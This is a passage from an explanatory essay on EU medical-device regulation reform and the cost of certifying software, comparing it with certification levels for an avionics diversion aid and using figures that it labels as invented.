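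Lawyers disagree about how the EU reform would affect the classification of medical software. Baker McKenzie (2025) expects some software to move to a lower class. Devices that reach the lowest class would not need an assessment by an outside body. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* expects almost all medical software to stay in class IIa or above. The European Parliament's health committee has since adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, but the changes are not yet law.

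The complaints about cost deserve serious attention. EANM (2026), the European association for nuclear medicine, supports strict regulation of medical devices but says that certifying software is so complex, slow and expensive that it discourages innovation. It is particularly worried about small companies and about hospitals that develop their own software.

The same would be true of small avionics companies. Suppose, using invented figures, that developing the diversion aid to level B instead of level D costs an extra €5 million. Spread over 1,000 airliners, that is €5,000 each, which an airline would hardly notice, but over 50 specialised aircraft it is €100,000 each, and the company might abandon the product. Fixed development costs always add more to the cost of each aircraft when the fleet is small.

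Designers can avoid some of this cost by having a small conventional program screen the airfields first, or by giving the aid a narrower job. Where neither is possible, a regulator may have to choose between approving a useful aid with less assurance than its hazard warrants and approving none. Classification by effect doesn't settle that choice, but it would stop the manufacturer from avoiding it by assuming that pilots will catch the errors.
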